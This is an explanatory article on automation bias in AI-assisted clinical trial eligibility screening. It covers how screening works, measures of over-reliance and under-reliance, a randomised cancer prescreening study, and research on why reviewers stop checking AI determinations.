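# Automation bias in clinical trial eligibility screening: how it arises, what it does to enrolment and what training can change

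## How trial eligibility is screened and where AI determinations enter

Eligibility screening establishes whether a patient can take part in a clinical trial. Each trial has a protocol, a document that sets out how the trial runs and lists the conditions participants must meet. Staff at the trial site compare those conditions with the patient's medical record. Sites increasingly use AI for part of this comparison. Software built on a large language model processes the record and returns a determination on each condition, which a staff member then checks.

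Automation bias means accepting an automated output instead of checking for oneself, and so repeating its errors. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) lists it among the recurrent risks of AI at trial sites, and rates the evidence on AI eligibility assessment as only moderately mature because researchers have tested the systems mainly on past records or in simulated screening. There is even less direct evidence on how screening staff behave when using these systems, and most of the relevant experiments tested physicians at other tasks.

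### From the health record to enrolment

Ruth Adler, an invented patient, is 63 and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Her lung clinic is a site for a phase III trial of a new inhaler, also invented. Phase III is the large, late stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Ruth qualifies only if she meets every inclusion criterion and none of the exclusion criteria. The inclusion criteria here are, among others, an age of at least 40, a diagnosis of COPD, and an FEV1 above 40% and below 80% of the predicted value. (FEV1 is the volume of air a person can blow out in the first second of a forced breath.) The exclusion criteria include a course of steroid tablets in the past six weeks.

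The process begins with prescreening, the review of existing records to find patients who may qualify. A research coordinator usually reviews the records and prepares the eligibility file. The coordinator finds Ruth's diagnosis in a clinic letter, her last FEV1 in a spirometry report and her prescriptions in a medication list. Ruth does not yet know about this review. If nothing rules her out, someone at the site contacts her.

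The next step is consent. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), its text of the international standard for drug trials, the investigator (the clinician responsible for the trial at that site) either conducts the consent discussion or delegates it to site staff. Ruth signs and dates the form before the formal screening tests begin. A nurse or technician then repeats the spirometry and takes blood, and a central laboratory may send back the results. The investigator must promptly review outside data like these when they bear on eligibility.

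The coordinator then puts the test results and record extracts together in the eligibility file. The investigator reviews the file, decides whether Ruth qualifies, and signs. After that the site enrols her, and the trial's randomisation procedure assigns her to the new inhaler or the comparison treatment.

AI determinations enter mainly at prescreening, and whether a wrong one is caught depends partly on the steps that follow. If the software wrongly passes Ruth on lung function, the repeat spirometry will probably reveal the mistake. If it wrongly passes her on steroid tablets, no test may reveal it, because that criterion is judged from the record and Ruth's memory. If it wrongly fails her and the coordinator agrees, the process stops and the investigator may never see her file.

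### How many criteria, and how long they take

Pivotal phase III protocols had an average of 31 eligibility criteria in 2015 and 35 in 2025, according to figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD) reproduced by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2026). Tufts CSDD's *Impact Report* (2021) gives an average of about 31 for each of phases I, II and III.

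Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, cite a steeper rise, from a median of 31 criteria in 2001–2005 to 49 in 2016–2020. They take these figures from a 2021 article on drug formulation. The Tufts figures look safer because they come from the centre that compiled them. Some of the disagreement may come from how criteria are counted, since one numbered criterion often holds several conditions. Callies and colleagues' software keeps such nested conditions together, and it identified 650 criteria in 36 phase II and III trials, or about 18 per trial.

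Screeners have to check each of those criteria against the patient's record, and records are long. At the 30 US sites that tried the software, the average file was 28 pages long and one in ten had at least 73 pages. Callies and colleagues take their estimate of screening time without AI from a 2012 study by Penberthy and colleagues in an oncology journal, which reported 50 minutes per patient in phase III trials, with as many as 88% of patients failing. At that failure rate, screeners spend about seven hours reading for each patient who passes.

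Reviewers at the 30 sites took about nine minutes on average when they had AI output, and half of the reviews took 5.5 minutes or less. Callies and colleagues, who work for Inato, the company that makes the tool, describe this as an 80% improvement. Their comparison involves different staff, trials and decades, and covers only prescreening. Review times alone also cannot distinguish reviewers who check efficiently from those who have stopped checking, because both finish early.

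### What an AI screening system takes in and returns

TrialGPT, the usual historical example, finds suitable trials for a given patient. Jin, Wang and colleagues built it on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and described it in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024). A coordinator usually has the opposite task of finding patients for a given trial, which researchers study less often on its own. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) covered 31 studies, of which ten dealt only with finding trials for a patient and two only with finding patients for a trial. Both tasks share the central step of checking one patient against one criterion.

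For that step TrialGPT takes in a patient note, divided into sentences, together with the trial's title, summary and criteria. It sends the model all the inclusion criteria in one request and all the exclusion criteria in another. For each criterion the model produces three things:

- a rationale, the text that explains how the patient stands in relation to the criterion;
- a citation, which here consists of the locations of the relevant sentences in the note;
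- a determination, the verdict itself.

For an inclusion criterion, the determination is "included", "not included", "not enough information" or "not applicable". For an exclusion criterion, "excluded" and "not excluded" replace the first two. The model is designed to give its rationale first so that it can base the determination on it. Other systems use simpler labels, commonly some version of "met", "not met" and "unclear".

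Three physicians judged TrialGPT's output for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. Its determinations matched their consensus in 87.3% of the pairs. The physicians' individual answers matched it in 88.7% to 90.0%, but they had an advantage because they had formed the consensus themselves. TrialGPT did better on inclusion criteria (89.9%) than on exclusion criteria (85.9%), where it tended to confuse "not excluded" with "not enough information" and "not applicable". 90.1% of the sentences it cited were relevant, and it missed about 12% of the sentences it should have cited.

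On a protocol with 35 criteria, 87.3% accuracy would mean four or five wrong determinations per patient, although some would be harmless confusions between labels. The test material was also easy in one respect, because the notes behind the 1,015 pairs came from a collection in which the average note had 89 words. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system on full health records. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* that TrialGPT's successor, TrialGPT 2.0, is already in use in real trial reviews.

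Jin and colleagues also ran a small user study in which two doctors screened six partly invented patients against six cancer trials. Each doctor screened half of the patient-trial pairs with TrialGPT and the other half without it. They took 42.6% less time with TrialGPT. Their accuracy was 97.2% with it and 91.7% without it, but on 36 pairs this is a difference of two decisions, which is too small to show that TrialGPT improved accuracy.

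A site needs a single decision on each patient, but combining the determinations on individual criteria into one has proved difficult. A strict rule would accept only patients who pass every criterion. Morrison and colleagues observe that this rule excludes many patients who may still be eligible in practice, and with 35 determinations, one wrong or missing answer is enough to exclude a suitable patient. TrialGPT instead calculates the share of inclusion criteria met and of exclusion criteria triggered, and has the model rate the patient's eligibility from −100 to 100. These scores can rank trials, but a coordinator has to accept or reject each patient. Callies and colleagues tried several rules that counted failed and satisfied criteria, but none acceptably balanced the risk of missing suitable patients against that of passing unsuitable ones. Their tool leaves the final decision to the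 reviewer, who confirms or corrects the individual determinations and then marks the patient as "To screen" or "Not eligible".

### Commission errors, omission errors and under-reliance

Callies and colleagues print one wrong output in full, from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The criterion was the same as in Ruth's trial, an FEV1 above 40% and below 80% of predicted. The output cites a spirometry result of 82%, but its rationale places 82% within the range, and its determination is "met".

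If the output concerned Ruth, a coordinator who confirmed it would make a commission error, which means acting on a wrong AI output even though the record contradicts it. The contradicting number is on the screen, in the citation, so the coordinator could find the mistake by comparing 82 with 80, without searching further.

An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it. Suppose a discharge letter on page 41 of Ruth's file mentions that she took prednisone, a steroid, for a week last month. Many systems pass only selected pages to the model to save money. If the letter is not among them, no warning appears, and a coordinator who waits for warnings never opens it. The software may also leave Ruth off its list of candidates, in which case nobody looks at her record. For exclusion criteria, omission errors overlap with commission errors, which are errors of acting on a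 wrong AI output, because an incorrect determination of "not excluded" is both a wrong output and a missing warning.

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. Suppose Ruth's true FEV1 is 62% and the software reads it correctly from a scanned table, but the coordinator, who has seen it misread tables before, marks her as unsuitable anyway. This is under-reliance because the coordinator overrode a correct determination without grounds, whereas checking the table first would not have been. Over-reliance and under-reliance can each put an unsuitable patient into a trial or keep a suitable one out.

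Data from the 30 sites suggest that reviewers treated findings for and against eligibility differently, though the data come from ordinary use of a product, not an experiment. Reviewers almost never disagreed when the software found that a patient met an inclusion criterion or did not meet an exclusion criterion. More than 80% of the disagreements arose where it had ruled a patient out. Callies and colleagues suggest that coordinators are reluctant to exclude anyone without looking further. A more worrying explanation is that reviewers checked the exclusions carefully but accepted the favourable findings with little scrutiny. We cannot tell which is right from these data, because the same feedback was used to calculate the tool's 87% accuracy. Reviewers saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so a wrong determination that a reviewer confirmed was counted as correct. Callies and colleagues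 also inferred some of the labels from the verdict on the whole patient, which may account for part of the pattern.

### Who answers for the decision

Under the ICH guideline, whose main text took effect in the European Union in July 2025, an investigator may delegate trial-related activities to "other persons or parties" but "retains the ultimate responsibility" and should keep appropriate oversight of them. Delegates need suitable qualifications and enough knowledge of the protocol, and the investigator must ensure there is a record of who they are. An investigator or sub-investigator who is a qualified physician or, where appropriate, a dentist or other qualified professional is responsible for trial-related medical decisions.

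The guideline's main section on investigators and its section on computerised systems do not mention AI, and the investigator section has no separate clause on signing off eligibility. The general rules therefore apply to screening tools. Under these rules, the investigator delegates screening to a coordinator, and the AI is a computerised system the coordinator uses to do it. When the coordinator confirms an AI determination, the investigator is as responsible for it as if the coordinator had read every page by hand. The investigator remains responsible when an outside company does the screening, even if the trial's sponsor proposed the company. Systems that a site deploys specifically for trials need validation before use, in proportion to the risk, and their users need training.

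The investigator's oversight should also be proportionate to the importance of the data and the risk to participants. The guideline does not specify how this applies when the investigator oversees a coordinator who is overseeing software. At each of the 30 sites in Callies and colleagues' study, one person reviewed the AI's output, including 12 site directors, 11 study coordinators and one principal investigator. With this division of work, the investigator may first see a determination after a colleague has confirmed it, with no sign that it came from software. Wójcik and colleagues raise the same problem from the regulator's side, since a site needs to decide which records to keep so that an inspector can reconstruct a decision that AI influenced.

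## How over-reliance is measured and what a trial with research staff found

A site that wants to know whether its coordinators check the AI's determinations will probably start with its own logs. If the software stores each determination next to the coordinator's answer, the site can count how often the two match. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's illusions about their own competence affect their use of AI, defines this measure, the agreement fraction, as the share of all decisions that match the system's.

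A high agreement fraction can mean that coordinators have stopped checking the AI's determinations, or that they check every one and the tool is good. If the AI is right on 95% of charts for a yes/no criterion, a flawless reviewer agrees with it on exactly 95% of them. Overrides are also weak evidence of careful checking, because coordinators may override determinations that were right.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out how much the figure leaves open. Suppose the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. If all their overrides fall on wrong answers, they end up 100% accurate. If all fall on right answers, they end up 33.3% accurate. The range narrows as people follow the AI more often. At 90%, they override one answer in ten, which can raise accuracy to 76.7% or lower it to 56.7%. (The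 paper prints 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, apparently by mistake.)

A coordinator can also agree with the AI without relying on it, for example by reading Ruth Adler's spirometry report and finding an FEV1 of 62% before seeing the determination "met". Errors can match independently too, since a coordinator may misread a table in the same way as the software. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for classing every accepted error as over-reliance based on one AI-supported answer. To separate the AI's influence from the person's own mistakes, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone.

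### Adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice

The most direct way to find out is to ask twice. The person reads the record and answers, then sees the AI's determination and answers again. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first answer and the AI already agree. On a yes/no criterion this leaves the cases where one of them is right and the other wrong, and each of the two measures uses half of them:

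- Adoption of correct advice = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Resistance to wrong advice = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Research papers usually call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both.

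The following invented table shows one coordinator, A, judging a single yes/no criterion in 12 charts.

| Charts | A's first answer | AI determination | A's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 6–8 | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | right |
| 11–12 | right | wrong | wrong |

In charts 6 to 9, A's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. A switched to the AI's answer in three of the four, so adoption of correct advice is 3/4, or 75%. In charts 10 to 12, A's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. A kept the right answer in one of the three, so resistance to wrong advice is 1/3, or 33%. Charts 1 to 5 count towards neither measure.

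A's score rose from 7 right answers to 8, which a site might report as a success. But the total doesn't show that A switched from a right answer to a wrong one on two charts. Two colleagues, B and C, gave the same first answers as A but reacted differently to the AI.

| Coordinator | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice | Final answers matching the AI | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
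| A | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

All three agree with the AI on 83% of charts, although the AI made B much better and C worse. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, does not distinguish them either, because it is 5 of 7 for all three.

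Both measures need a lot of data, because only certain disagreements count. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer, and only 48 of the 736 decisions could count towards resistance. Measuring resistance takes even more data when the tool is good, because there are few wrong determinations to resist.

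Asking twice also changes the task, because coordinators usually see the determination before forming a view. Someone who has already recorded an answer may be more willing to defend it, so this method could overstate coordinators' resistance in normal work.

Researchers can do without the first answer by comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this with reviewers who checked legal files requirement by requirement, much as a coordinator checks eligibility criteria. It counted an error as over-reliance when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on an item that unassisted reviewers got right. Such errors were few for any one requirement but occurred across requirements, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

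A coarser test splits the items by whether the AI was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one group saw the model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model was right, this group's accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of people without help. When it was wrong, the difference was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People followed the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was not. Neither study concerned trial screening, but screening software could be tested in the same two ways.

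### How reliance turns into accuracy

A simple formula connects these habits to the accuracy of a person working with AI on a yes/no criterion. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *o* the chance that the person overrides a right determination, and *d* the chance that the person corrects a wrong one. The final answer can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the person left it alone, which happens with probability a(1 − o), or the AI was wrong and the person corrected it, which happens with probability (1 − a)d. So:

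accuracy with AI = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)d

Coordinator A's charts provide a check on the formula. The AI was right in 8 of 12 charts, and A overrode it in one of those 8, so a = 8/12 and o = 1/8. A corrected one of the AI's 4 wrong determinations, so d = 1/4. The formula gives 7/12 + 1/12 = 8/12, which matches the table.

A hypothetical reviewer overrides 3% of the AI's right determinations, corrects 30% of its wrong ones, and would be 80% accurate without AI. These values do not come from a study of screening staff.

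- On a criterion where the AI is 90% accurate, the result is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.903. The reviewer gains about ten points.
- On a criterion where the AI is 60% accurate, the result is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.702. The reviewer loses about ten points.

The reviewer behaves the same way on both criteria, so the AI improves the reviewer's accuracy where it is right more than about 75% of the time and reduces it where it is right less often. If a protocol contained one criterion of each kind, average accuracy would be 80.25%, almost the same as without AI, and a site that looked only at the average would conclude that the tool made no difference.

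We can also convert *o* and *d* into the two measures of reliance if we assume that the coordinator and the AI make mistakes independently and that the coordinator never abandons an answer the AI shares. At an unaided accuracy of 80%, adoption of correct advice is then 85% and resistance to wrong advice is 37.5%. The independence assumption is generous, because a faint scan or a contradictory letter is likely to mislead both, and the coordinator then has no correct answer to keep.

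Keeping the same habits on every criterion is a mistake only if the reviewer could have known better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes misjudging how often the AI is right from judging that well but still deciding badly on the information in the individual case. A coordinator who knows that a tool is 87% accurate overall may not know that it is 60% accurate on one criterion. Accuracy figures for each criterion would help that coordinator, but not one who has the contradicting lab value on the screen and does not read it.

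Accepting a wrong determination is therefore sometimes reasonable. If the AI is right 99 times in 100 and the record contains nothing to check it against, the best policy is to accept every determination, even though one in 100 will be wrong. Accepting the wrong one is not automation bias, because the person had no way to check it.

### The randomised evaluation of cancer prescreening

The most direct evidence on screening staff comes from a cancer prescreening experiment published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University who co-led the study, describes it in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* as the first randomised trial to evaluate both the accuracy and the time savings of people and AI prescreening together.

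The experiment compared a research coordinator alone, the AI alone, and a coordinator with the AI. According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, coordinators in the combined arm received a list of the facts the software had extracted and a ranking of the patients most likely to qualify. The software, from the company Mendel.ai, read scanned pages, picked out medical facts and the relations between them, and drew inferences using both machine learning and explicit rules. The reviews took place between August 2023 and July 2024, so the AI's own accuracy is a poor guide to current systems.

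The trial used 355 de-identified charts of patients with colorectal cancer or non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer. Syfrah (2024), another copy of the registry entry, gives the scoring rule. Two or three clinicians established the correct answers without knowing which arm an answer came from. A coordinator's answer counted as accurate only if it matched theirs exactly, and the main result was the share of accurate answers per chart, averaged over all charts.

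Coordinators with AI were 76% accurate, and those without it were 71% accurate. If each chart had 13 criteria, as in the preliminary report described below, that would mean about three wrong answers per chart with AI and nearly four without. The AI alone did worse than the coordinators alone, according to the university's account, Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. A less accurate tool can still improve coordinators' accuracy if it is strong where they are weak, or if they catch enough of its errors.

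The gain varied widely by criterion. Accuracy was 91% with AI and 81% without it on biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that indicate whether a targeted drug may work. Accuracy also improved on tumour staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread. But coordinators with AI did worse than those without it on ECOG performance status.

The university's account also includes an estimate that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. This is a projection, because the study used past records and nobody was invited to join a trial. The randomised trial described in HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) used a different tool and did measure enrolment.

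It is hard to say how far the results apply to other coordinators. *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, by Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg, reports that two coordinators did all the reviewing in the final analysis presented at a 2025 cancer conference. With some 355 charts, the five-point difference in their work is unlikely to be due to chance. But a sample of two is too small to show how much coordinators vary, and a reluctant or overconfident third might have produced a different pattern. Winship describes the work as taking place at a single cancer centre, although the charts came from community oncology practices and the registry lists two universities as sites.

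Mendel.ai paid for the study. Winship states that the company had no role in its design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. However, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, the conference version by Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, discloses that Parikh had an ownership interest in Mendel, an advisory role with the company and research funding from it to the university. The nine listed co-authors declared no relationships. The clinicians were blinded, which limits how far such interests could have influenced the scoring, and some of the published results, including the one on time, are not what a vendor would have chosen.

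### Whether the AI saved time

The researchers' registered hypothesis was that coordinators with AI would match the accuracy of those without it and work faster, and early results were consistent with this. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, a planned interim analysis presented in 2024, covered the first 74 charts. Two coordinators reviewed charts in blocks of 20, with or without the AI's annotations by random assignment. The median review took 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 minutes without. Accuracy was 78.7% with AI and 76.7% without, a difference too small to show that the AI-assisted reviews were better. The AI alone was 63.5% accurate.

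The time difference disappeared in the full study. Parikh reports about 37 minutes a chart in both groups and says the AI did not save time. Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg report a median of 32 minutes and also describe no time saving, only that the AI did not slow review.

The earlier result still circulates. Mendel's chief executive, Karim Galil, told the journalist Abigail Beaney in 2024 that staff were "significantly faster" with the software. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, writes that the human-AI teams matched manual accuracy and substantially reduced processing time, which fits the interim analysis but not the final one. Wójcik and colleagues go further and report that both accuracy and efficiency improved in the randomised evaluation. The lead author's account of the completed study is the better source on efficiency.

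Parikh believes that staff spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work, and that this may help prevent over-reliance. This is plausible, but a total of 37 minutes does not show how a coordinator divided the time. Coordinators in an experiment also know that somebody will score their answers. The nine-minute average at Callies and colleagues' 30 sites came from ordinary prescreening, though with a different tool and different records. A site under pressure to show savings could cut the checking time that Parikh credits for the benefit.

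### Signs of over-reliance and under-reliance

ECOG performance status, named after the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group, grades how well a patient copes with daily life:

- 0: fully active
- 1: unable to do strenuous activity, but able to walk about and do light work
- 2: able to look after themselves but not to work, and up for more than half of waking hours
- 3: capable of only limited self-care, and in a bed or chair for more than half of waking hours
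- 4: completely disabled
- 5: dead

Many cancer trials admit only patients with a performance status grade of 0 or 1, so the step from 1 to 2 can decide eligibility. Clinicians often disagree about the grade. *Patient reported outcomes can improve performance status assessment* describes a comparison of ratings by oncologists, nurses and patients in 206 people with advanced lung cancer, where agreement was typically moderate. *Performance status assessment in cancer patients* found that observers agreed less about sicker patients, who are near the eligibility limit.

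Parikh reports that staff who used the AI performed worse in areas where it was badly wrong, and calls this automation bias. The formula predicts this pattern for a criterion with low *a* and a reviewer with low *d*. The comparison is better evidence of harm than the usage data from the 30 sites, where every reviewer used the software, because charts were randomly assigned to come with or without AI output. Coordinators reviewing a chart without that output could not have copied a wrong ECOG grade from the AI.

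But the researchers inferred over-reliance from accuracy on each criterion. Neither public account describes a first, unaided answer for the charts with AI, which is needed to calculate resistance to wrong advice. ECOG accuracy could have dropped for other reasons. A coordinator might distrust an incorrect grade, search further and settle on a different wrong one. The scoring could also contribute, because answers had to match the clinicians' exactly. Writing 1 where they wrote 0 was an error, even in a trial that admits both. With several criteria compared, one may come out worse partly by chance, and neither account gives the size of the ECOG difference.

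The study also found a sign of under-reliance. In some areas the AI was right but staff were sceptical, and coordinators with AI did worse than the AI alone. Parikh calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A person with AI is less accurate than the AI alone when a × o is larger than (1 − a)d, that is, when the person introduces more errors than they correct. If the AI is 95% accurate on a criterion and the reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, overriding 1.6% of its right determinations, or about one in 63, is enough to cancel the benefit. So a coordinator who does worse than a very accurate tool may be checking conscientiously and making an occasional mistake, and the gap alone does not show that they distrust the tool.

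Counting errors chart by chart would show more about reliance on the software than comparing averages. The interim analysis compared the two arms in pairs. If each chart had one review with AI and one without, the researchers could take the charts where the software gave a wrong ECOG grade and count how often the unaided coordinator got the grade right while the assisted one repeated the software's error. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* made the same kind of count with legal files. Counting the charts where the software was right and the assisted coordinator was wrong would measure under-reliance.

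## Why reviewers stop checking

Checking is hard to keep up because most of the determinations a coordinator sees are right. Suppose a new screening tool gets one determination in 50 wrong. In the first week, the coordinator checks all 200 determinations against the records and finds four errors. The other 196 checks only confirm the tool's results. With patients waiting, the coordinator checks 100 the next week and finds two errors. A month later, the coordinator checks only 20 a week and finds no errors in two weeks out of three.

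The tool is as accurate as it was at the start, but the coordinator now checks less often and so finds fewer of its errors. A coordinator who counts every unchecked determination as correct will now estimate the error rate at about one in 500. That estimate increases the coordinator's trust in the tool and seems to justify checking even less, although the coordinator has learned nothing new about it.

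Later steps in the trial could correct this estimate, but only for errors that a test reveals. The coordinator may never learn that the software missed Ruth Adler's prednisone or wrongly ruled her out. This sequence is an inference for trial staff, because the experiments that support parts of it tested people in other jobs.

### What it costs to find an error

If one determination in 50 is wrong and a check takes two minutes, a reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error found. In general:

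minutes per error found = t ÷ (e × d)

Here *t* is the length of a check in minutes, *e* the share of determinations that are wrong, and *d* the chance that a check reveals an error when there is one. The figure of 100 minutes assumes that checks reveal every error. If they reveal only 80%, it rises to 125 minutes.

Finding each error also takes longer as the software improves. At TrialGPT's error rate of 12.7%, a reviewer who spends two minutes checking each determination would find an error about every 16 minutes. With a tool that is wrong once in 200 determinations, the reviewer would find one about every 400 minutes. The more accurate tool is still preferable because it leaves fewer errors to find, but checking its output is much less rewarding.

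Checking every criterion can take more time than the software saves. At two minutes each, checking the 35 criteria of an average phase III protocol would take 70 minutes per patient, whereas Callies and colleagues cite 50 minutes for screening a phase III patient by hand. Reviewers at their 30 sites took about nine minutes per patient, or about 30 seconds per criterion, since each trial had about 18 criteria.

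Coordinators cannot avoid skipping some checks, and skipping them is often sensible. However, the coordinator spends the two minutes a check takes, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient and the trial, so a check that seems not worth the time to the coordinator may be worth it for the patient. The time needed to check also doesn't explain every failure. In several experiments, people accepted wrong suggestions when the contradicting evidence was already in front of them.

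### Where attention goes

Researchers long treated automation bias as separate from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and explains them by how people allocate attention.

In their account, complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task is the easiest to neglect because it carries on without attention, while manual work stops. A coordinator who is also booking visits and answering a sponsor's queries is in this position.

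Automation bias also involves attention. A person may never look up the information that contradicts the aid, or may look at it without taking it in. The latter would explain why a coordinator accepts an FEV1 of 82% when the upper limit is 80%. Parasuraman and Manzey's model also includes a feedback loop like the one in the example above. While the system works, inattention has no visible consequences, so the person becomes less attentive until they notice a failure.

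Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it six weeks later. The software missed cancers in 14 cases and raised false alarms in 14, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

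Experienced readers made these omission errors, and their eye movements fit the attention explanation. The size of the drop is less informative, because the test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Every reader also did the AI round second, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the drop.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that complacency is too easy an explanation. They argue that such errors may often come from how people decide under uncertainty, and that a person's use of the computer depends on the case, the person's skill and the tool's design. A coordinator with an ambiguous clinic letter might weigh the software's determination carefully and still be wrong, and telling that coordinator to pay more attention would not help much.

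### Why eligibility is costly to verify

Verification complexity is the difficulty of checking an automated output against other information. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research on automation bias and found it in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis and had high verification complexity. The prevailing view had been that automation bias occurred only when people were multitasking.

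This pattern comes from studies that measured automation bias in different ways, and few of them tested it statistically against a control condition. It does not prove that making checking more difficult causes people to accept more, though the effort involved gives a reason to expect it. *Check the box!* (2023) studied a task similar to screening, the preselection of job applicants with AI, and found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

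Some eligibility criteria are much harder to verify than others. The first two criteria in the table come from Ruth's trial, and the others are typical of cancer trials.

| Criterion | What a coordinator needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| FEV1 above 40% and below 80% of predicted | One number in the latest spirometry report |
| No steroid tablets in the past six weeks | Every prescription, clinic letter and discharge letter that might mention a course, with its dates |
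| No more than two earlier lines of treatment | The treatment history from every hospital involved, and a view on what counts as a separate line |
| ECOG performance status of 0 or 1 | A recent grade from a clinician, or a description of daily life from which to judge one |

Scattered records are one reason for the difference. Ruth's family doctor may have prescribed the prednisone, a hospital may have recorded it in a discharge letter, and the lung clinic's own medication list may omit it. Timing adds to the problem. The six weeks are counted back from a date that keeps changing, so a determination that was right when the software processed her record can be wrong by the time she enrols.

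Earlier treatments are also hard to check because, although one passage can show that a patient had a treatment, no single passage can show that she didn't. When the software returns "not excluded" for steroids, the most it can cite is a medication list without steroids on it, so the coordinator has to search the rest of the file to verify this.

Suppose the FEV1 check takes 20 seconds and the steroid check takes 15 minutes. If the software is wrong once in 50 times on each, the coordinator spends about 17 minutes for each FEV1 error found and 12.5 hours for each steroid error. Anyone short of time will check the FEV1, even though the repeat spirometry would probably have caught that error anyway.

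The effort of checking could also help explain why reviewers at Callies and colleagues' sites almost never disagreed when the software found that an exclusion criterion did not apply, but this is conjecture because nobody recorded which pages they opened. Apart from the effort involved, a fluent rationale may make searching the record seem unnecessary.

### Whether experience protects

The best-known experiment on experience and automation bias comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

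| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists gave between two and three correct ratings on average, compared with between five and six for very experienced radiologists. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other two groups to follow the system when it suggested a category that was too high.

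The table compares the radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions but not without any, so part of each gap may come from the right suggestions helping. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the first ten suggestions, all correct, established the system's credibility, and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use. That opening run resembles the start of the cycle in which correct outputs build trust, but every radiologist saw the same kind of run, so the experiment cannot show how much it affected the results.

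The middle column shows that the three groups were less than three percentage points apart when the suggestions were right. If the radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was wrong once in 50, their overall accuracy would range from about 78% to 82%. A site that used average scores to identify vulnerable staff would therefore miss most of the difference in how they respond to errors.

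In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings.

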